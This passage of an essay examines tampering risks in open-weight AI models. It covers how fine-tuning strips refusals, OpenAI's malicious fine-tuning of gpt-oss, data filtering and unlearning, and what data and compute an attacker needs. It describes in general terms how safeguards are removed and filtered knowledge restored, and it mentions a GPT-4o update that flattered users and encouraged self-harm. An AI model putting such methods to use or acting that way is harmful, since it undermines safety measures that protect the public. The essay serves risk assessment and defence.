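# What Data Should We Assume an Attacker Has? Judging Tampering Risks in Open-Weight AI Models

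## Open-weight models, tampering attacks and the data they need

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine what the model outputs for any given input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send questions and receive answers without access to the weights. Others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States, have published the weights of some of their models. Most such releases leave out the training data and training code, which is why Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

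Releasing a model's weights has clear advantages. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that its developer would never have adapted for them. Users also don't give up much ability by choosing an open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models it tested were four to seven months behind the most advanced closed models on hacking tasks, the only skills it covered.

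Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer therefore has to test what an attacker could turn it into, which requires assuming what training data the attacker has. A model may look harmless if the attacker is assumed to have no data but dangerous if they are assumed to have a rich collection of specialist papers.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and tampering

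Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. Most of what a model can produce about virology or French history comes from this stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that support this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once learned.

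Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal contracts or medical notes. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in a 2024 report on models with widely available weights that this kind of customising typically takes much less technical knowledge and computing power than training a new model from scratch.

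Developers also fine-tune their models. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, whether that text asks for a cake recipe or a poison recipe. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further until it declines harmful requests.

A tampering attack changes a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to undo its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Researchers have mostly studied tampering by fine-tuning, though Casper and colleagues list other methods, such as deleting some of the weights or merging two models. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. In that case, the company can at least monitor what customers do and close accounts.

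### Removing refusals and teaching knowledge

Someone who tampers with a model may want to unlock knowledge it has but withholds, or to add knowledge it lacks. These goals require very different data. An attacker with the first goal needs a way past the model's safeguards, while an attacker with the second has to get data containing the missing knowledge from somewhere else.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to stop the model from declining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If refusal training is such a wrapper, that would explain why a little more fine-tuning removes it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from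 the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that the attacker need not collect them because the model itself can generate them. Fine-tuning on harmless data has also sometimes weakened refusals by accident.

Many users can skip this work. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Some models also have few refusals to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology (useful for both good and harm) tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. A tester can therefore assume that an attacker can get past refusals while assuming almost nothing about the attacker's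 data.

Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material before a model is first trained, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues reason that no later user can reactivate a capability the model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models without dual-use biology texts, then attacked them, and found the filtering far harder to undo than safeguards added after training. Data access matters mainly for attacks on filtered models, because an attacker who wants the missing knowledge in the weights needs a domain corpus, which is a collection of specialist text or data on one field, good enough to teach a model that field.

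Filtering seems to reduce a model's knowledge but not its willingness to comply, so it does not replace refusal training. Developers who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text did not reliably get models that behaved better under attack. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model can pick up rudeness or readiness to comply from almost any text because neither requires precise facts, whereas the facts of a science appear in a small share of the documents. Casper and colleagues read the evidence similarly and add that removing a whole scientific field has worked better than removing a niche topic within one.

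The two aims are harder to separate than the library makes them look. Developers have also tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Tse and colleagues report that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples has brought it back. So a model that fails every question on a subject may still hold all the answers, or only some of them. If it holds only some, one round of fine-tuning restores some knowledge and adds some, and a better score afterwards does not show how much of the gain came from each.

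A filtered model can still draw on a hazardous document that the user gives it or that it finds with a search tool. This attack requires no fine-tuning, but it does require the document. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model could work out hazardous knowledge from harmless texts that passed the filter.

### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI has no comparable way to withdraw. At the time of their writing, people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

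Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but copies on private disks remain. Some developers do not use a central host. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no single point of control.

The assumption about the attacker's data matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company that misjudges its attackers can add a filter later if it still controls the model. Once the weights are published, its judgement has to hold for everyone who will ever have a copy, including people who get better data years later. The company therefore has to take its precautions before publication. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and published the full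 weights only after its safety evaluations.

### Marginal uplift

That an attacker could use a model for harm does not settle how much the model matters, because the attacker might have managed as well without it. In AI evaluation, "uplift" usually means a change in what people can do that results from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Marginal uplift makes the comparison explicit. For one and the same attacker,

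marginal uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative),

where P stands for probability and the best alternative is whatever that attacker would otherwise use: textbooks, a search engine, a closed model, an older open one.

Marginal uplift must be measured for the same attacker, a condition that is easy to break, especially when data is involved. In an invented example, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success with public tools, 4 per cent with a specialist corpus to read, and 6 per cent with the corpus and a model fine-tuned on it. For an attacker who already has the corpus, the model's marginal uplift is two percentage points. Comparing the 6 with the 1 gives five points, but three of those come from the corpus alone.

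The idea comes from the broader notion of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk from closed models and existing technology such as web search, and found that most past studies had not made this comparison clearly. NTIA adopted the approach and counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models of the same kind, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights already in circulation.

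Under that last condition, every release can pass if each adds only a little risk beyond the one before, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one. NTIA itself cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

The second term of the subtraction is hard to measure in practice. Researchers commonly compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so the comparison group may also be getting AI help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more explicit procedure. It estimates the risk first with no significant use of AI and then with AI in full use, and does so separately for scenarios that each pair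 one level of attacker with one kind of target. Separate estimates matter because a single figure for "the attacker" would average over very different people.

### Four kinds of attacker

For biological misuse, most potential attackers fall into four classes. A novice has basic scientific schooling and no specialist laboratory experience. Developers often set their alarm levels with roughly this person in mind. Anthropic's concern in 2025 was help for people "with basic STEM backgrounds". Google DeepMind warned that revisions of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model might soon reach a "critical capability level", which O'Brien and colleagues explain as harmful uplift for novices. A trained individual or small group has relevant education or laboratory practice but no government backing. An insider works in a legitimate laboratory or company, which trusts them and gives them access. A state programme has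 its own staff, money, facilities and data.

These attackers stand to gain different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly get information and troubleshooting help, and are still limited by their expertise and the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into operations. Insiders bypass checks on identity and authorisation, so safeguards inside a model are less relevant to them. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced laboratories can make use of it. These categories match the four classes only loosely, because a lone actor may be a novice or a professor.

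Tse and colleagues sort attackers by their skill with AI, which is separate from skill in biology. Their groups range from ordinary users who run whatever they can download, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources like those of an AI developer. They mention proprietary data only for the top group. They also stress that the groups interact, since a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it for people who couldn't have done so themselves. Knowledge could spread the same way. If someone fine-tunes a model on a good corpus and publishes it, a novice can use the model without ever having seen the corpus.

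The need for computing power is unlikely to stop many attackers. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They write that it is unclear whether the need for training data meaningfully limits attackers. If a test gives the attacker an expert corpus, we need to ask which real attackers it represents and what the model adds for them.

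## The case for assuming that the attacker already has the data

One argument for assuming that the attacker already has the data is that the developer then does not have to estimate who might misuse the model or what data they hold. Nobody has good figures on either. Instead, the developer has its own testers collect the best data they can and use it to try to make the model as dangerous as possible. If the resulting model is not dangerous, an attacker with less data should not be able to produce a dangerous one either.

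Assuming that the attacker already has the data is easier to defend for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Nobody can recall released weights, so the risk depends on whether anyone ever obtains a good corpus. A corpus may take a lot of time and money to assemble, but later users only have to copy it. If someone publishes a model fine-tuned on it, a novice does not need the corpus at all.

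Sharing changes the arithmetic. In an invented example, 200 groups are able to assemble a corpus, and each has a 1 per cent chance of retraining a model on it and publishing the result. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Each group is very unlikely to do it, yet it will probably happen, and once is enough.

People already modify models and share them for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

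Tse and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for testers. A company can judge a closed model by how the finished product behaves with its refusals and monitoring in place, but it should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, which they call the "upper envelope". Asking the released model questions gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so testers have to tamper with the model themselves to get a closer estimate.

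### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using a method called malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's testers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), can collect data on the harmful field, and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The testers themselves were probably better equipped, since they had OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods and some of its in-house data.

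One part of the attack rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general ability largely intact. The other part trained the model in the relevant field. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained it on a mix of public question sets, OpenAI's own sets and some synthetic exercises, and taught it to use a web browser while it worked.

In a footnote, they write that assembling some of these datasets takes expertise "likely greater than what a novice would have", which helps them estimate an upper bound on the risk from novices. OpenAI was testing whether the model reached the threshold for "High" biological capability. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get anyway, in creating known biological threats.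 The simulated attacker, however, is an expert with at least a million dollars to spend. A result below the threshold still holds for novices, because if the expert cannot turn the model into something that would help a novice that much, the novice cannot either.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

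On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on questions about tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice or from colleagues that written instructions do not fully convey) and scored lower on the other three. It beat the human expert baseline on long written answers but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had made training data for that task. On four more tests that the team ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the model averaged about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

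The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though often not by much. Its scores on the long written answers were within noise of those of all three rivals. It clearly beat them on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but so did gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning. The comparison also exaggerates its lead, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals in the same way and so underestimated how capable an attacker could make them.

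The model's hacking ability barely improved. The team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Its score on professional-level puzzles that it had not trained on rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together, no model completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from problems such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which more hacking data would not obviously fix.

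Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, neither of which requires a domain corpus. Perhaps a corpus adds little to a model already trained on much of the public literature, or perhaps this corpus was not good enough. Wallace and colleagues list the small size and incomplete coverage of their data among the study's limitations. They also say that further pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have produced larger gains. They did not try this, so the study does not show how much a better corpus would have added.

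OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same training to stop it from refusing requests. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from its general ability. The team infers that an attacker may not get a quick improvement by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

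That inference rests on one pair of models, which may differ in other ways too. Also, after halving, a fact that appeared in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred. O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology much more thoroughly and saw a large effect. Based on both results, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can work but may depend heavily on how developers carry it out.

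Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They write that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, though the company also considers threat models and available safeguards. Like Bengio and colleagues, they caution that small increases across many releases can add up. All five authors worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, and that is a reason to want outsiders to repeat the exercise.

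### How other researchers describe the attacker

OpenAI described its attacker in more detail than most academic researchers do. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed an early method for making safeguards survive thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. They assume an attacker with full access to the weights but limited computing power. They reason, sensibly, that someone who could afford a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost could train their own model without safeguards. They set no comparable limit on data. They tested the method against up to 28 attacks, and some of the simulated attackers had datasets that were not used to train the defence.

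This omission matters little for refusals. But Tamirisa and colleagues also tried to restrict what models know about biological, chemical and computer security, and an attacker's success there may well depend on the data.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present *TamperBench*, a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences. They too assume a worst-case attacker, who has full access to the weights and internal activations, tries many attacks in many configurations, and keeps whichever does the most damage. Their threat model puts no limit on the attacker's data. Their attacks pushed all 21 models tested above 0.74 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, with little loss of general ability. In a smaller trial on a model with 70 billion parameters, fewer than a hundred harmful examples were enough.

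Hossain and colleagues tested refusals and left filtered models for later work. Some other recent studies of refusals also assume that the attacker has the data. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), the attacker already has a set of harmful questions and answers, and in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker controls every aspect of the fine-tuning, including the data. The assumption is reasonable in both studies because getting past refusals takes so little data. It becomes a strong assumption only when a tester applies it to a filtered model.

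Hossain and colleagues also provide a good illustration of how much depends on the description of the attacker. Researchers had designed several of the defences with weaker attackers in mind. So the team took two of them and tried a weaker attack, with less training and only a small share of harmful examples. After some adjustment, a defence called Booster brought one model's harmfulness score down from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, both defences left every score at 0.82 or higher. A developer could honestly report that Booster works or that it fails, depending on which attacker it had in mind. (The weaker attack differed in both data and amount of training, so the experiment does not tell us how much of the difference came from data.)

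### What developers have published since gpt-oss

Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma3. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting or filtering training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with a published tampering test. Casper and colleagues point out that the other developers may have run tests without reporting them. If so, outsiders can't check what attacker those developers assumed.

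A later example is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how the American company tested its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Besides its own evaluations and reviews by four outside organisations, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested their dual-use knowledge and skills. These versions gave no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

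Thinking Machines presents this test as a way to find worst-case capabilities and credits OpenAI with the framework. Its attacker is much weaker than OpenAI's, because the test as described removes refusals but doesn't train the model on a domain corpus. The difference may be small for a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, as OpenAI's results suggest, but it could be very large for a model whose training data was filtered to exclude it. Thinking Machines says it wants to find out whether developers can withhold dangerous specialist knowledge during training. If it releases a model built that way, a test that only removes refusals would miss the most important attack, which is training the model on the withheld knowledge.

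Tse and colleagues say developers should treat worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open release, but they do not specify what data the tester should have. A developer could follow their advice with a few refusal-breaking examples or with the best corpus its experts could put together.

Developers' safety policies do not settle the matter either. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. Microsoft distinguishes people with a general science education from people with doctorates. Amazon's February 2025 policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in its passage on biological and similar weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers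 such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not made this kind of disclosure, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they assume before they test, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance, and suggests six attributes to specify: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Data is not a separate attribute. The other attributes give some indication of it, since a well-funded team of biologists will probably find better papers than a student working alone, but two teams with identical profiles could still hold very different data. If the aim is to make results comparable, developers should specify the data separately.

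Old results also go out of date quickly, because a ceiling applies only to the model tested. Amazon (2026) introduced an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and reported that it outperforms GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from the previous generation of closed models, on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. A model from August 2025 gained little from extra biology data, but that is weak evidence about how much a model like Ergo would gain. A stronger model might need the data less because it already contains more of the knowledge, or it might make better use of the data.

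### What a ceiling leaves out

A generous test is most useful when the model passes, because the developer can then stop worrying about which attackers have which data, having paid only for the test. But this works only if the testers did better than any attacker will. OpenAI's team had more money and skill than almost anyone outside the leading AI companies, yet it lists several ways in which it may have fallen short, including its data. A state programme with its own unpublished results might have a better corpus. The "worst case" in the study's title is therefore the worst that these testers managed with what they had. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

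If the model fails, the developer learns much less. It knows that someone with an expert corpus, a skilled team and a large budget could build something dangerous, but not whether ten people in the world could do this or a hundred thousand. The risk depends heavily on that number, which in turn depends partly on the model's size. Casper and colleagues may be right that a typical tampering attack costs tens of dollars, but Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect misuse of such models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

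The reply is that one capable group can do the work and give the model to everyone else. This is the best argument for the generous assumption, but it depends on how likely each group is to retrain a model and publish it, which nobody has measured. In the example above, each of 200 groups had a 1 per cent chance of doing so. If the chance is 0.01 per cent instead, the probability that any of them does it falls from 87 per cent to about 2 per cent. A state weapons programme has good reasons to keep its data and models to itself. A terrorist group might want to publish but be unable to assemble the corpus. The thousands of models without refusals show that people like to share what is easy to make, but they are weak evidence of how many would share something that took experts months.

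The publisher need not be malicious, though. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for harmless capabilities, such as general skill in science, could also give it dangerous ones. A university group might train an open model on many virology papers to help with vaccine research and put the resulting model online, as academics often do. This seems to be the most likely way for the sharing argument to prove correct, because such a group has the data, the skill and a reason to publish. A developer therefore cannot estimate the risk by counting only bad actors.

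Assuming that the attacker already has the data can also make filtering look less useful than it is. Filtering works by forcing the attacker to find what the model never learned. A tester who supplies an expert corpus has already done that part of the attack, so the test measures only how much extra training the attacker then needs. If that training takes an afternoon, the filter looks nearly worthless, even if no real attacker without government backing could have assembled the corpus in a year. A developer who relied on this test alone would have little reason to filter.

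## The case that good training data is the main obstacle

To put missing knowledge back into a filtered model, an attacker needs both suitable text and computing power. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models and tried to undo the filtering, then argued in August 2025 that the text may be much harder to get than the computing power.

### Building the filtered models

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and removed documents on dual-use biology before training the others. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged document. A milder version used a small AI classifier to let some harmless documents back in during the last stage of training.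 Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The researchers needed to test what the models had learned with questions that were safe to publish, so they used a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. They chose the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones and removed whatever they judged too sensitive.

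Some evidence suggests that the proxy works. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions for private testing, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. The public test therefore seems to track knowledge that is somewhat more dangerous too. It does not measure the ability to use that knowledge, and Li and colleagues caution that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

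Multiple-choice tests are also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

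### Attacking them

For the attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the same subjects as the test. Training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. This took the models through the whole corpus twice, about 300 million tokens in all. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, with more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards the team had added after training.

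Few real attackers would be so well prepared. Li and colleagues had gathered the corpus from the papers behind the test questions, so fine-tuning on it trained the model on the test's source material. O'Brien and colleagues had also used this corpus to draw up their blocklist, so the simulated attacker got back much the same kind of text as the filter had removed. The models still held up, which speaks well for filtering.

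The team then repeated the training with Wikipedia text instead of the biology corpus. This quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. An attacker with plenty of computing power but no specialist text would have gained nothing from training the filtered models. This is the study's most direct evidence that data matters.

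O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They studied only one size of model, which handled only text and had no training as a chatbot. To save money, they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, so their models are weaker than other open models of the same size. They tested only proxy knowledge, and only with multiple-choice questions. A better attack might have recovered more of that knowledge. O'Brien, the lead author, has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he could have made the risks even clearer.

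### Pricing the attack

O'Brien and colleagues do not think ten thousand training steps is a lot. Anyone who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) study protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, but in a footnote they estimate the cost of one of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs. The run takes nearly ten hours on a single high-end chip, which comes to about $50 at $5 an hour, or half a cent per step. If a new safeguard lasted ten times as long, the attacker would have to spend another $450.

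So a safeguard that only adds steps will not deter a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues believe that high-quality data "may become a key bottleneck" instead. They report that making WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and infer from this that a good fine-tuning corpus could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. A corpus of truly hazardous material could be much harder to assemble, because fewer people have the expertise.

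Dividing one figure by the other gives

$200,000 ÷ $50 = 4,000.

On these numbers, data costs four thousand times as much as computing. A developer who believed this would worry much less about how many training steps a safeguard survives and much more about who could assemble the dataset.

### What the $200,000 paid for

The ratio is very rough, mainly because the $200,000 is what Li and colleagues say it cost to develop the test questions, not a corpus. The set has about 4,000 questions in biology, computer security and chemistry, so each cost about $50 on average. Academics and consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Two more specialists screened every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and outside lawyers helped check that publication complied with US export rules.

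An attacker who wants to retrain a model does not need test questions or legal advice on export controls. Li and colleagues collected their biology corpus from published papers and do not state its cost, which may have been a small part of the budget.

The $50 estimate is also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues write that their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs. If each run took 17 hours, one run would cost about $170. The cost also rises with model size, because the computing needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The same training on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000.

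The table shows how much the ratio changes. The first row uses the WMDP figure, the second uses the low end of O'Brien and colleagues' "tens of thousands", and the third uses an invented figure for a month of a research assistant's time.

| Cost of the data | Computing at $50 | Computing at $170 | Computing at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 4,000 | about 1,200 | 40 |
| $20,000 | 400 | about 120 | 4 |
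| $4,000 | 80 | about 24 | 0.8 |

In most of these cases data still costs more than computing, but the expense no longer looks prohibitive, since a determined group can raise $20,000.

Data may also be harder to obtain than these cost figures suggest. The WMDP corpus is a harmless proxy that could be built openly from published work. Someone collecting dangerous material might need unpublished results and would have to avoid drawing attention. Dollars are not a very good measure of this difficulty. A state laboratory may already own the data, while a novice with $200,000 may not be able to tell a useful paper from a useless one, or know whom to ask.

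The $50 may not buy a successful attack, either. Maiwald and colleagues say it takes roughly 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted up to that point. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about their own models, the $50 attack fell short and the price of a successful one is unknown. A longer attack might also need more text, because the models had already seen every document twice.

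Maiwald and colleagues' estimate applies only if the attacker has a suitable dataset and can fine-tune a language model. They say that attackers may not always have such a dataset, and that some may currently lack the skill to fine-tune.

### How much text is enough

The price of a corpus depends on how large it has to be. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used a lot of text, but two later studies suggest that much less may be enough. Both later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

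Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed medical text. They compared removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, with removing only the medical words and phrases within a document. They measured the damage by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the original computing to match the models trained without the documents, and one seven-thousandth to match those trained without the words and phrases. Filtering also did more damage in larger models than in smaller ones.

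Then they fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered ones, and filtering looked less impressive. With whole documents removed, the largest model needed only about 1.5 times as much text to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning. With words and phrases removed, it needed about 13 times as much. Larger models also needed less text in proportion to their original training. A filter can therefore leave a model with very little knowledge of a subject and still be easy to undo for someone who has the right papers. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that data is what the attacker lacks, but it also means that filtering protects less if the papers are easy to get.

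In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up after training on 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of one novel. Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger safeguard, in which they interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as much. They note that both amounts are small in absolute terms. The stronger safeguard would add little difficulty for an attacker who already had twenty novels' worth of good text.

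One novel's worth of text is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. The gap is probably due partly to how the models were tested. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as recovered once it predicts the next token of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. A model can get better at that by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style without learning many facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about facts. The models in the medical studies were also much smaller, so the unfiltered ones presumably knew less medicine and were easier to match.

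Neither result settles how much text an attacker would need to make a large modern model useful for something dangerous. But the amount could easily be far below 300 million tokens, which would make it cheaper to collect.

### Corpora that already exist, and AI that can write new ones

O'Brien and colleagues describe getting good training data as an obstacle, but they used a corpus that Li and colleagues had already built. Their experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do with good data, but doesn't measure how hard that data is to get.

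It also illustrates how sharing weakens their argument. If *n* attackers share a corpus that cost *D* dollars, and each spends *C* dollars on computing, then

cost per attacker = *D* ÷ *n* + *C*.

At the WMDP figure of $200,000 for data, plus $50 for computing, a lone attacker pays $200,050. If a hundred attackers split the cost of the corpus, each pays $2,050, and if a thousand do, each pays $250. The data still accounts for $200 of that $250, four times the cost of the computing, but a total of $250 would stop hardly anyone.

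But people share the WMDP corpus because it is harmless, and the formula matters for a hazardous corpus only if that corpus leaks. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they published their models and code but, out of caution, held back the documents their filter had removed. Any developer who filters carefully ends up with a similar collection, sorted by subject, and has to protect it, because an attacker who obtained it could skip the most expensive part of the work.

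AI systems can also help prepare data, and this objection has probably become stronger since O'Brien and colleagues wrote. They used AI for much of their own data work. One model extracted the blocklist terms from the corpus, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, wrote a thousand new test questions from paper summaries. Li and colleagues had given very similar work to human experts about a year earlier. If AI can do the sorting and checking, a budget spent mostly on expert hours is a poor guide to what a corpus would cost now.

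In another experiment, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the corpus with false information, hoping that a model trained on it would learn incorrect biology and be harder to retrain. Claude produced thousands of specialist-looking documents, but they did not have the intended effect. Fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects that biology-like text helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions. AI can therefore produce a large corpus quickly, but the size of the corpus is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it, and a higher score does not prove that the model has learned anything true.

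AI help is also limited because a model can only write down what it knows, what it can work out or what someone gives it to read. An attacker who already has a model that knows the dangerous subject and will write about it at length has little reason to retrain a filtered one. AI help should therefore greatly reduce the work of sorting and cleaning published text, but do much less for someone who lacks access to unpublished results.

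### From effort to effect

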